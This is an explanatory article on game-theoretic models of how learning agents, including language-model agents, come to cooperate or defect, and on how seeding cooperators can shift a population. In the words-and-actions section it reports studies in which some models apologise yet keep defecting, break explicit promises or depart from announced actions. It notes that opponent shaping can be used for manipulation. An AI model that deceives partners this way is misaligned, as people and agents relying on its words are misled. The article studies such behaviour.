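# How learning agents become cooperative or aggressive, and whether adding cooperative agents changes the group

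## What it means for an agent to learn a cooperative or an aggressive style

Software agents increasingly bargain and trade with each other on behalf of people or firms, and many learn from these interactions. For example, an agent that lost out by trusting a partner may trust less next time. An *adaptive agent* is one whose behaviour toward others changes with its past interactions. Its *interaction style* is its stable tendency in how it acts (cooperating or taking advantage) and how it talks (conciliatory or hostile).

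*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which enterprises, research labs and individual developers each deploy agents with their own objectives, and no central authority can dictate everyone's training. A designer who wants the whole population to cooperate controls only a few of its members, the *seed agents*, whose behaviour the designer fixes or trains before placing them. One result suggests that these few may be able to change the rest. In a team of five language-model agents (programs trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive), one trained seed raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. But the teams decided by majority vote and the seed had a vote, so the increase combines the effect of the seed's own vote with its influence on the others.

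The Cooperative AI Foundation's course page *Cooperative Agents* treats a formal definition of "cooperative" as an open research problem. It gives a practical reason not to define a cooperative agent as one that always puts the common good first, which is that most people choosing an assistant would prefer one that negotiates good deals for them. Game theory avoids this difficulty by specifying the payoffs, so that cooperation becomes a particular move in a particular game. This definition is narrower than the everyday idea, but it lets researchers count how often agents cooperate.

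### The prisoner's dilemma

In a *social dilemma* each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row; Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. With the payoffs that most of the literature uses, the row player's first:

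| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, but two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. The same holds for any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S is the sucker's payoff (0).

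Mutual defection is the game's only *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. If the players met only once, the analysis would need little more than this.

### Repeated play and three strategies

When the same players meet again, each can reward or punish what the other did before. If they knew which round was the last, neither would have anything to lose by defecting in it. Knowing that, neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. (Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not in fact behave this way.) The usual model gives the game a fixed chance of continuing after every round, so that the players don't know which round is the last.

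Three strategies for the repeated game recur throughout this research. An *unconditional cooperator* cooperates whatever others do, and an unconditional defector always defects. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It is the simplest *reciprocator*, an agent that cooperates only with those who cooperate (or who have a good reputation).

Tit for tat became famous by winning a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas that Robert Axelrod held in the early 1980s, with programs submitted by game theorists. It then won a second tournament against sixty-two rivals, all submitted by people who had seen the results of the first. Its reputation has since declined somewhat. It finished fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament that closely followed Axelrod's design, and it performs badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat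 players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep alternating defections. With any steady rate of error, their average payoff falls to that of two players choosing at random, which is 2.25 a round instead of 3 with the payoffs above. No strategy is best against every set of opponents. For example, always defecting earns the most among players who ignore the past but does poorly among players who never forgive a defection.

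### The stag hunt and the basin of attraction

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt hare or stag. Hare gives a payoff of 3 whatever the other hunter does, while stag gives each hunter 4 if both choose it and nothing to a hunter who chooses it alone. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the game has two equilibria, both hunting stag or both hunting hare, because each hunter does best by matching the other. With these numbers, stag has the higher expected payoff only for a hunter who thinks the other will join with a probability above three quarters.

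In a stag hunt, a hunter who keeps hunting hare is being careful. But a careful defector and a greedy one make the same move, so you can't tell them apart from their moves alone. The difference matters a lot to a designer, because the careful one only needs assurance that others will cooperate in order to cooperate too.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) showed this with slightly different payoffs from the table above and a 0.6 chance of another round. With that chance and the table's payoffs, a match lasts 2.5 rounds on average, and two tit-for-tat players earn 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each. An unconditional defector facing tit for tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which averages 6.5 in total, while its partner earns 1.5. Two defectors earn 2.5 each. So tit for tat is now the best reply to itself (7.5 against 6.5), and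 constant defection is still the best reply to itself (2.5 against 1.5).

When agents playing these two strategies pair up at random in a large population, tit for tat earns more on average if over half the population already plays it, and less if under half does. If agents move toward whichever strategy earns more, the population ends in general cooperation from any start above one half, and in general defection from any start below. Each of those ranges is a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which a learning process ends in the same outcome. The edge of the basin gives a first estimate of the *critical mass*, the smallest share of seed agents that moves the rest of the population to a different outcome.

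That edge can move a long way. If the chance of another round is 0.9, a match lasts ten rounds on average, and the same calculation puts the edge at one seventeenth, or about 6%. A designer who can add only a few cooperative agents would have a much better chance with this population. Skyrms was pessimistic about the general case because hunting hare pays best when nearly everyone does it, and a wide class of adaptive processes returns the population to that state. A model with only two strategies is also more favorable to cooperation than most settings. Once everybody reciprocates, unconditional cooperators do just as well and can spread without any visible change in behavior, which gives a defector who arrives later somebody to exploit.

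### How an agent learns from its dealings

So far we have simplified learning to "moving toward whatever earns more." Real agents learn in quite different ways, and a seed that influences one kind of learner may have no effect on another.

Some agents change their *weights*, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour. Reinforcement learning is a training method that updates the weights to make moves that earned high rewards more likely. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes static agents, which stop developing once training ends, from agents that keep learning in deployment. This kind of learning does not lead to cooperation by default. According to *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), when two learners each adjust their strategy in the direction that most improves their own payoff, they typically converge to mutual defection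 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though a population whose members learn at different speeds can escape it.

Other agents learn by writing things down while their weights stay fixed. In Hsing and colleagues' Sugarscape simulation, a hundred language-model agents trade sugar and spice on a grid and starve if they run out of either. Each agent has a store containing its trading history with every partner, a trust score between 0 and 1 for each, and transcripts of recent conversations. After every encounter, the agent reflects and may revise its own written rules, for instance to avoid trading with a particular agent. Erasing the store would return the agent to its starting state.

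A language model can also change its behaviour in response to the text in its context, without stored memory or new weights. This is called *in-context adaptation*. The text need not record anything that happened to the model. For example, in *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told their models how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone and who had apologised for it. In-context adaptation is similar to using stored memory, since a language model's memory also reaches it as text. The two differ in how long the text lasts and who selects it.

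Finally, a behaviour can spread without any agent working it out for itself, either because agents imitate whoever is doing well or because copies of successful agents replace unsuccessful ones. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026), new agents inherit the policy of successful ones. The standard mathematical model of this process is the *replicator dynamics*, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less.

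Whether agents learn by copying or by calculation can change where the group ends up. Golman and Page (2009), in *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions*, compared copying with individual calculation, in which each agent switches to the best reply to what everyone is currently doing. With two actions, both rules lead to the same outcome from any given starting point, but with more actions the outcomes can differ. Their example has two cooperative hunts and one safe action. The safe action yields 3, and each hunt yields 1 plus five times the share of the population taking part, so a hunt beats the safe action once more than 40% have joined. Suppose 39% begin in one hunt, 30% in the other and 31% playing safe. The larger hunt yields 2.95, which is less than 3, so calculating agents leave it and everyone ends up playing safe. Under copying, actions that do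 better than the population average spread. The average here is about 2.83, so the larger hunt grows past 40% and takes over. Golman and Page proved that, in this class of games, copying reaches cooperation from every starting point from which calculation does, and from some others.

When all the agents are learning at once, an agent can choose its moves based on what the others will learn from them. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*, and the Cooperative AI Foundation compares it to how people behave with a puppy. In theory, a designer can use it to bring about cooperation in agents whose design and objectives they can't control, but it is equally useful for manipulation.

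### Words and actions

An agent can send friendly messages and still defect. Ufeoshi and colleagues gave four commercial language models an invented outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, let both players decide whether to apologise, showed each the other's message, and then asked for the next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after rounds in which its partner had exploited it, and kept defecting even when the partner cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised after rounds in which both sides had cooperated. In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take on some of its partner's penalty. After one side had defected alone, apologies of this kind from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro preceded mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral did not, so even an apology that includes taking on a penalty is an uncertain guide to what follows. Each model played only against a copy of itself and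 made a single move afterwards, so the study is good evidence that an agent's words and moves can conflict, but weak evidence of how often they would over a long relationship between different models.

Conversely, some agents rarely cooperate but also rarely deceive. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes groups of models deciding how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Without a manager or any way to communicate, Grok cooperated 16% of the time and Qwen never did. When they could communicate, Grok rarely deceived others (0.9%), whereas Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them. Counting only cooperative moves would make the two models look similar, but a partner who relied on promises would find them very different.

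Broken promises are also an imperfect measure of aggression. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, found that nine leading models departed from a publicly announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. However, the experimenters had assigned the announcements, so the models were going back on words they had not chosen. Breaking a promise can also help everyone. Suppose a group will suffer a large loss unless someone makes a sacrifice, and nobody has offered. An agent that announced it would stay out and then volunteers has broken its word, but the whole group benefits. Shi and colleagues sorted departures by who gained for this reason. If a seed makes its neighbours politer, a designer still has to look at their moves to find out whether they have become more cooperative.

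### Three tests of steering

A designer starts with ten agents that all defect in every round and replaces two of them with unconditional cooperators. The average cooperation rate rises from 0 to 20%, although the other eight agents have not changed.

The whole rise here is the *seeds' own contribution*, and anyone claiming to have steered a population has to subtract it. The remainder is the *spillover*, the change in the behaviour of the agents that are not seeds. If a share s of the population are seeds that cooperate at rate a, and the others cooperate at rate b, the average is s × a + (1 − s) × b, and only a change in b is spillover. If the average in the example had risen to 50%, three of the eight ordinary agents would have been cooperating, and b would have risen from 0 to 37.5%. Attributing that rise to the seeds would still require a comparison with a similar group that had no seeds,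 because adaptive agents may change their behaviour without them.

The payoffs suggest why unconditional cooperators might produce no spillover. If every pair among the ten agents plays a match of ten rounds on average, each defector earns 90 before the seeds arrive. With two seeds in the group, each of the eight remaining defectors earns 170, because it has two partners to exploit, and each seed earns 30. Any agent learning from experience in that group learns that defection earns more than it used to. Two tit-for-tat seeds would earn 102 each against the defectors' 98, so an agent that copied the best earner would copy them. A single tit-for-tat seed would earn 81 against the defectors' 94, because it has nobody to cooperate with.

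The last test is *persistence*, which means that the change lasts after the seeds are removed. Suppose the eight have all adopted tit for tat. If the designer then replaces the seeds with two ordinary defectors, reciprocating will still yield a higher payoff than defecting, because the group has moved into another basin of attraction. If the eight cooperated only because the seeds kept arguing for it or paying for it, cooperation should decay once the seeds leave.

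Hsing and colleagues point out that in their own removal test, the remaining agents could still see the outcomes of earlier rounds, which the seeds had helped to produce. Continued cooperation might therefore reflect that record more than any lasting change in the agents. They suggest a cleaner test, in which agents that once played with a seed start a fresh game together. How much this could show depends on how the agents learn, since an agent that had adapted only to the text in its context, without new weights or a stored memory, would bring nothing into the fresh game.

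## Mathematical models of how experience makes a learner cooperate or defect

Two pairs of agents with the same learning rule, payoffs and initial tendency to cooperate can end up with one pair cooperating in every round and the other defecting in every round. This happens because a few early rounds go well or badly by chance, and everything the agents learn afterwards builds on those rounds. The simplest models show this most clearly, because each agent consists of only a few numbers and you can work out every change by hand.

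### Repeating what was good enough

Macy and Flache published a model of this kind in 2002, using a learning rule that Bush and Mosteller had proposed in 1955. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated the model and explained much of its behaviour. Each agent has a probability of cooperating and an *aspiration level*, the payoff above which a round counts as satisfactory. It knows its own moves and payoffs and nothing about its partner's. After each round it first calculates a stimulus between −1 and 1:

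stimulus = (payoff − aspiration) ÷ (the largest distance between the aspiration and any possible payoff)

It then changes the probability of the action it has just taken:

- If the stimulus is positive: new probability = old + (1 − old) × learning rate × stimulus
- If the stimulus is negative: new probability = old + old × learning rate × stimulus

The other action gets whatever probability remains. Macy and Flache mostly studied a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for defecting alone, 3 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection and 0 for cooperating alone. With an aspiration of 2, a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting probability of 0.5, one round has these effects:

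| What happened | Payoff | Stimulus | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | +0.5 | 0.625 |
| Agent cooperated, partner defected | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Agent defected, partner cooperated | 4 | +1 | 0.25 |
| Both defected | 1 | −0.5 | 0.625 |

When one agent exploits the other, both become less cooperative, because the victim did badly by cooperating and the exploiter did well by defecting. When both defect, both become more cooperative, because a payoff of 1 is less than they aspired to. These effects balance when each agent cooperates with a probability of about 0.37. From almost any other pair of probabilities, a round on average moves the agents toward this balance, where both cooperate in only about 13% of rounds.

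### A lucky run of cooperation

The pair can still escape from this mostly uncooperative state by luck. Macy and Flache called the escape *stochastic collusion*. With the numbers above, each round of joint cooperation closes a quarter of the distance between an agent's probability of cooperating and 1. Starting from 0.5, a run of such rounds takes both agents to 0.63, 0.72, 0.79 and 0.84. Each step makes another round of joint cooperation more likely, so a run that gets far enough tends to continue. (A partner that cooperated unconditionally would be a mixed blessing here, since exploiting it pays 4 and reinforces defection more strongly than 3 reinforces cooperation.)

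If one agent defects during the run, when both have reached a 0.9 probability of cooperating, both probabilities drop to 0.45, and the pair needs six joint cooperations in a row to get back. Izquierdo and colleagues give a pair starting at 0.9 about a 44% chance of never defecting again. The same calculation gives less than 1% for a pair starting at 0.5. But a pair that fails can try again for as long as the game lasts, and with these settings it will eventually cooperate for good.

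The time learners take to reach reliable cooperation depends heavily on their learning rate. In simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues, nearly all pairs with a learning rate of 0.5 were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. Pairs with a learning rate of one sixteenth still had cooperation probabilities clustered around 0.37 after more than two million rounds. Raising that probability to 0.9 takes seven joint cooperations in a row at the faster rate and almost sixty at the slower one. For practical purposes, the slow learners had settled into mostly defecting.

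If agents sometimes make a move they did not intend, every run of cooperation eventually ends. Fast learners stopped cooperating from time to time but soon started again, while slower learners usually took many rounds to do so.

### How much the agent aspires to

Stochastic collusion requires an aspiration level between 1 and 3, so that joint cooperation satisfies the agents and joint defection doesn't. Values near either end of this range still work poorly. At an aspiration of 2.9, joint cooperation gives a stimulus of only 0.03, which barely reinforces it. At 1.1, joint defection gives a stimulus of −0.03, which does little to move the agents away from it. Macy and Flache therefore described the workable range as narrow.

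If the aspiration is below 1, joint defection also satisfies both agents, so identical pairs of learners can end up behaving differently. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated pairs with an aspiration of 0.5 that all started with a 0.9 probability of cooperating. About 70% ended in permanent cooperation and 30% in permanent defection, though only chance made the pairs differ. If the aspiration is below 0, even being exploited is satisfactory, so a pair can settle with one agent always cooperating and the other always defecting, although the two started out identical. If the aspiration is above 3, no outcome satisfies both agents, and the pair never settles.

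The 70% figure also depends on the assumption that nobody makes mistakes, so it is less encouraging than it looks. When both agents are mostly cooperating, one accidental defection is enough to move them both away from cooperation. When both are mostly defecting, one accidental act of cooperation makes defection more likely, because the cooperator gets 0 and becomes less likely to cooperate again, while its partner gets 4 for defecting. They move toward cooperation only if both cooperate by accident in the same round. When Izquierdo and colleagues added rare mistakes, their simulations suggested that defection was the only outcome that would persist in the long run.

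Macy and Flache found that letting agents adjust their aspiration toward the payoffs they receive makes cooperation less stable and defection more stable. After a long period of joint cooperation, the aspiration approaches 3, so a payoff of 3 no longer reinforces cooperation and the agents recover poorly from a defection. After a long period of joint defection, it approaches 1, and the agents lose the dissatisfaction that used to push them to stop defecting.

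This problem seems to come from the particular rule more than from aspirations themselves. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) also models adaptive aspirations, but with a modified rule that leads pairs to learn to cooperate across wide ranges of settings. Izquierdo and colleagues likewise point to a family of aspiration models that often end in cooperation. Agents in these models have some tendency to repeat their last move, whatever it earned.

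### Treating the partner as part of the environment

Q-learning has no aspiration level. The agent keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth (its *Q-value*) and usually takes the action with the higher estimate, trying the other one occasionally in case it has improved. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, give the update rule for an agent that has just taken an action and received a reward:

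new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × highest current estimate − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. Each update changes only the estimate for the action just taken. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0, an agent that estimates the value of cooperating at 2 and then earns 3 from it will raise its estimate to 2.1.

The partner enters this rule only through the reward, so the agent treats the partner as something that affects payoffs but doesn't respond to the agent's actions. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the partner cooperates with probability x, cooperating earns 3x on average and defecting earns 5x + (1 − x), which is 1 + x more. Accurate estimates will therefore favour defection whatever the partner does. They don't account for the possibility that x is low because the agent defected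 earlier.

The same comparison explains why simple gradient learners, which shift their behaviour in whichever direction raises their own payoff, end in mutual defection. If the partner's behaviour is held fixed, raising the probability of cooperating changes an agent's payoff at a rate of −(1 + x). This rate is negative wherever the pair starts, so both agents keep moving towards defection.

In a stag hunt the same learners have two basins of attraction, so their starting points determine whether they both end up hunting stag or both hunting hare. With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier, the rate is 4x − 3, where x is now the partner's probability of hunting stag, so an agent becomes more likely to hunt stag only when x is above three quarters. If one agent starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.7, the first agent's probability falls and the second's rises. The second crosses three quarters before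 the first falls below it, so both then rise and the pair ends up hunting stag. A pair starting at 0.8 and 0.6 ends up hunting hare, because the first agent falls below three quarters before the second rises above it. If both learn at the same speed, they end up hunting stag only if the average of their starting probabilities is above three quarters.

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) finds a similar result for two agents that remember the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma and learn by SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. They can end up always defecting or playing *grim trigger*, in which each agent cooperates only after a round in which both cooperated. The outcome depends on which agent changes its strategy first, which depends on their initial estimates.

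The partner's behaviour can matter as much as the starting point. In *On Adaptive Emergence of Trust Behavior in the Game of Stag Hunt* (Fang, Kimbrough and colleagues, 2002), a Q-learner played 500 rounds of a stag hunt against opponents with fixed strategies. By the end it always cooperated with tit for tat and never with an opponent that always defected.

### Cooperation from outdated estimates

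Simulated Q-learners nevertheless sometimes cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma for very long periods, even with no memory of past rounds. Goll and colleagues traced this to how Q-learners update their estimates of each action's value. A Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it just took, so its estimate for the other action goes out of date. Earlier mathematical models left this out because they in effect updated both estimates in every round.

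This can produce cooperation. For example, suppose two agents (with α = 0.1 and γ = 0) have been defecting against each other, and both have an estimate of 2 for cooperating from earlier play. Their estimate for defecting falls toward 1, and when it reaches 1.9 they both switch to cooperating. Cooperating now earns 3, so its estimate climbs toward 3, while the estimate for defecting stays at 1.9 because neither agent is defecting. An agent that then tries defecting gets 5, but this raises its estimate for defecting only from 1.9 to 2.21. It takes about five such tries before that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating.

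Agents that rarely try the other action can cooperate for so long that an observer would think the cooperation was stable. Goll and colleagues show that in their model this cooperation is only temporary, and that a partner could exploit it. They also found that if the discount factor is high enough, the agents never settle and their behaviour cycles indefinitely. This is awkward for designers, because agents that have cooperated for thousands of rounds may be moving towards defection even though nothing has disturbed them.

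Outdated estimates can produce more lasting, partial cooperation when agents choose actions by a different rule. In Goll and colleagues' model, the probability of an action rises smoothly with its estimate. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) considers agents that take the action with the higher estimate, except for occasional random tries. They play the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent cooperates by giving up some payoff so that its partner gains more. Because the estimates for the two actions update at different frequencies, they can stay about equal, and the agents then switch between the actions and cooperate part of the time. The derivation assumes that both agents start with the same estimates, so it does not cover pairs in which one is initially more trusting.

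Results differ this much over a detail of the exploration rule, so it is hard to say in general when independent learners will cooperate. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* describes the conditions as contested, and I expect them to remain so while researchers keep changing the learning rule along with the game.

### What one round of memory changes

A learner that remembers the last round can discover that its partner responds to what it does. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) study the smallest case in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*. Each agent separately estimates the value of cooperating and of defecting after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A strategy specifies a move after each outcome, so each agent has sixteen possible strategies. At most three of them form an equilibrium when both agents play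 them: constant defection, grim trigger, and *win-stay, lose-shift*, which cooperates if both agents made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

When two agents both use win-stay, lose-shift, a single defection leads to one round of mutual defection, and then both resume cooperating. Whether this punishment is enough to deter defection depends on the payoffs. Suppose an agent earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. An agent that defects earns 5 and then 1, while one that continues to cooperate earns 3 and then 3. The totals are equal, but later rewards count for less, so defecting is slightly better. If defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5, sufficiently patient agents do better by cooperating.

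Meylahn and Schäfer's agents never stop exploring, so they keep moving between strategies. How much of their time they spend cooperating depends largely on how far apart their estimates for the two actions are. A pair leaves a strategy when a series of unlucky rounds reverses the order of these estimates, which takes more bad luck when the gap is wide. From this, Meylahn and Schäfer derived a boundary between settings where agents are expected to cooperate most of the time and settings where they are not. The boundary predicted the results of their simulations well, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) between 0.85 and 0.95. They are interested in pricing algorithms, where "cooperation" between sellers means high prices for buyers. The model covers only two agents who always meet each other.

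*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) models a whole population in which successful strategies spread by copying. When the discount factor, a measure of patience, is below a critical value, the population ends in defection from every starting mix that contains all the strategies, however large the initial share of cooperative ones. Above that value, cooperative equilibria can exist, and the outcome depends on the starting mix. In the earlier contest between tit for tat and constant defection, the corresponding threshold is a one-half chance of another round.

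How well these models describe people also depends on the options the learner chooses between. Many people learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but most reinforcement models fitted to experiments failed to predict this. Izquierdo and colleagues report Erev and Roth's explanation that those models let players learn only about single moves, and that the predictions improve once players can also learn about whole strategies such as tit for tat.

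### Agents that can talk

The agents in these models cannot communicate, which is a serious omission, particularly for a stag hunt. Two gradient learners who both start at 0.7 will end up hunting hare, although each would hunt stag if it expected the other to. Among people, one believable promise to hunt stag might change the outcome. In the model, a promise would have no effect because an agent's expectations change only through play.

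A modeller could add messages as extra moves and let the agents learn their value from experience. This would still miss that language-model agents have been trained on a vast number of promises, threats and apologies before their first round, and may react to one immediately. Similarly, an insult that leaves the payoffs unchanged has no effect on a Q-learner, but it might well affect how a language model plays the next round.

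Language-model agents that adapt only through their context or a stored memory also have no learning rate in the sense these equations use. A record of four joint cooperations might make such an agent more likely to cooperate a fifth time, as it does for Macy and Flache's learners, or it might lead the agent to infer that its partner is easy to exploit. The outcome depends on how the particular model responds to the text, which the equations do not describe.

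## Mathematical models of adding cooperators to an adapting population

An agent that moves toward whatever earns more will respond to a seed agent only if the seed changes which action earns more. An unconditional cooperator doesn't change this in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game, which Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) use in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, a cooperator gives up c to give the partner a larger benefit b. If a share p of an agent's partners cooperate, the agent earns pb by defecting and pb − c by cooperating. Seeds raise p, which makes everyone better off, but defecting still earns c more than cooperating. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, the gain from defecting is 1 + p, so seeds make defection more attractive.

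Seeds that cooperate only with cooperators can make cooperating more rewarding than defecting. Suppose they make up a share s of the population and can tell in advance who cooperates. A cooperator then receives an average benefit of sb that a defector doesn't get, so cooperating earns more than defecting once s exceeds c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, seeds must make up more than a third of the population. They also need reliable information about strangers. If the same agents meet repeatedly, a seed can respond to its partner's past behavior instead, and far fewer seeds may be enough.

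### Tipping a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, even unconditional seeds can change which action has the higher payoff. With the payoffs used earlier (3 for hare, 4 for a shared stag), hunting stag has the higher expected payoff once more than three quarters of the population do it. If everyone else starts out hunting hare and always plays the best reply, the seeds alone would have to make up that share. If the payoff for hare were 1, they would need to make up just over one quarter of the population.

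Once the population has tipped, the ordinary agents hunt stag because the other ordinary agents do, so the seeds can leave without changing anything. Replacing them all at once with hare hunters is riskier, and is safe only if the edge of the basin is below one half. If the edge is at one quarter and 26% of the agents were seeds, the remaining 74% are well above it. If the edge is at three quarters and 76% were seeds, the remaining 24% go back to hunting hare. A designer could avoid the problem by replacing seeds one at a time, so that each newcomer learns to hunt stag before the next arrives.

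### How many reciprocators a repeated dilemma needs

Suppose the donation game continues after each round with probability d. Agents meet at random in a large population, and strategies that earn more spread. With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.8, a match lasts five rounds on average, and the row player earns these totals:

| | Against tit for tat | Against always-defect | Against an unconditional cooperator |
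|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | (b − c)/(1 − d) = 10 | −c = −1 | (b − c)/(1 − d) = 10 |
| **Always defect** | b = 3 | 0 | b/(1 − d) = 15 |

If a share x plays tit for tat and the rest always defect, tit for tat earns more when

x(b − c)/(1 − d) − (1 − x)c > xb

Moving the terms with x to one side gives x(b − c)d/(1 − d) > c, and therefore

x > c(1 − d) / (d(b − c))

With these numbers the threshold is 0.2/1.6, or 12.5%. As before, longer matches lower the threshold. It is 2.6% at d = 0.95 and 50% at d = 0.5. If d is below c/b, no share of reciprocators is enough.

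A designer who makes 20% of the agents tit-for-tat players would therefore lead defectors in this population to switch, since tit-for-tat players would earn 1.2 on average and defectors 0.6. If the designer later replaces the original tit-for-tat players with defectors, tit-for-tat still earns more than defection as long as the agents that switched make up over 12.5% of the whole population.

### Unconditional cooperators raise the threshold

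Unconditional cooperators would do much worse as seeds, as in the earlier group of ten agents. If they make up 20% of the population and everyone else defects, the defectors earn 3 on average, and an ordinary agent that tried tit for tat would earn about 1.2.

They also make it harder for reciprocators to spread. If unconditional cooperators make up a share u, each defector gets ub/(1 − d) from them while tit for tat gets only u(b − c)/(1 − d). Adding these terms to both sides of the comparison gives a new threshold:

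x > c(1 − d) / (d(b − c)) + uc/(b − c)

When unconditional cooperators make up 20% of the population (u = 20%), the share of tit-for-tat players needed for reciprocity to spread rises from 12.5% to 22.5%, because defectors can exploit the unconditional cooperators. In a population with 15% tit-for-tat players and no unconditional cooperators, reciprocity would spread. If the designer then turned another 15% of the agents into unconditional cooperators, the threshold would rise to 20% and defection would spread instead. Adding cooperators can therefore make the ordinary agents less cooperative, and the effect depends on the type of cooperator as well as the number added.

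### Mistakes and drift

These thresholds assume that nobody makes mistakes. When tit-for-tat players make mistakes, they can get stuck retaliating against each other, and in a long match their average payoff per round falls from 2 to 1. Longer matches lower the threshold for reciprocity, but each mistake can then reduce payoffs for more rounds.

Added cooperators can forgive some defections to stop the retaliation, but this also benefits defectors. In five-round matches without mistakes, tit for tat needs a starting share of 12.5%. A version that forgives one defection in ten needs 19.4%, and one that forgives one in five needs 28%. If it forgives more than about 58% of defections, defectors earn more than it does at any share. Hilbe and colleagues mention a generous tit for tat that does well by forgiving with probability 1 − c/b, but they assume that matches never end. With b = 3 and c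 = 1, that probability is two thirds, which is too forgiving for five-round matches.

Once nearly everyone cooperates, the population can drift toward unconditional cooperation, as described earlier. Mistakes speed up this drift because unconditional cooperators don't retaliate and so earn more than reciprocators. Setting x = 1 − u in the second formula shows that a defector earns more than a reciprocator once unconditional cooperators exceed about 58% of the population.

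Drift toward unconditional cooperation is a reason to leave some seeds in place. Suppose 20% of the agents are seeds that always play tit for tat, and all the others have drifted to unconditional cooperation. Defectors will spread at first by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. But once the unconditional cooperators have fallen below 15%, the seeds earn more than the defectors again, and reciprocity can recover. Without the seeds, there might be too few reciprocators left for that recovery.

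The strategy that takes over may also differ from the one the added cooperators play. Hilbe and colleagues simulated a finite, well-mixed population in which a randomly chosen agent copies another with a probability that rises with the other's payoff. Occasionally an agent tries a random strategy. When only constant defection and win-stay, lose-shift were available, the population could stay stuck in defection for a long time. When tit for tat was also available, the population could leave defection, because in an endless match tit for tat does as well against defectors as another defector would, so it can spread by chance. Once defectors were rare, win-stay, lose-shift outperformed tit for tat and replaced it.

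In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well across diverse settings. So a designer shouldn't assume that a famous strategy is the best one to seed a population with.

### When agents copy without looking closely at payoffs

Unconditional cooperators can still change a population whose members sometimes copy agents that earn less. Researchers on evolutionary games call these cooperators *zealots*. Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, modelled an infinite population in which every pair plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in each generation. An agent earns T for defecting against a cooperator, 1 if both cooperate and 0 otherwise. Each ordinary agent then copies the move of a role model, chosen with probability proportional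 to 1 − w + w × the role model's payoff, where w is the *intensity of selection*. Copying is random at w = 0 and depends only on payoffs at w = 1.

Because the zealots never copy anyone, random copying turns defectors into cooperators more often than the reverse. Payoffs push the other way. If there are y zealots for every ordinary agent, Masuda showed that everyone ends up cooperating when

T ≤ 1 + y/w

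For T = 1.5, five zealots per hundred ordinary agents are enough at w = 0.1, but fifty are needed at w = 1. With only ten zealots at w = 1, the same equations predict that twenty of the hundred ordinary agents cooperate. Masuda found that the number of zealots mattered a lot, but that it made little difference if they stuck to cooperating only 90% of the time.

This spillover is real but fragile. Once the zealots leave, any remaining defectors earn more than the cooperators, so defection spreads again. If none remain, cooperation lasts because agents in this model can only copy moves that others are making, but a few new defectors would be enough to undo it.

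Whether zealots would increase cooperation in a given population therefore depends on how closely its members attend to payoffs. Masuda cites an experiment in which people failed to imitate the best performer about 30% of the time, but adds that such experiments are also evidence against extremely weak selection, in which payoffs barely affect whom people imitate.

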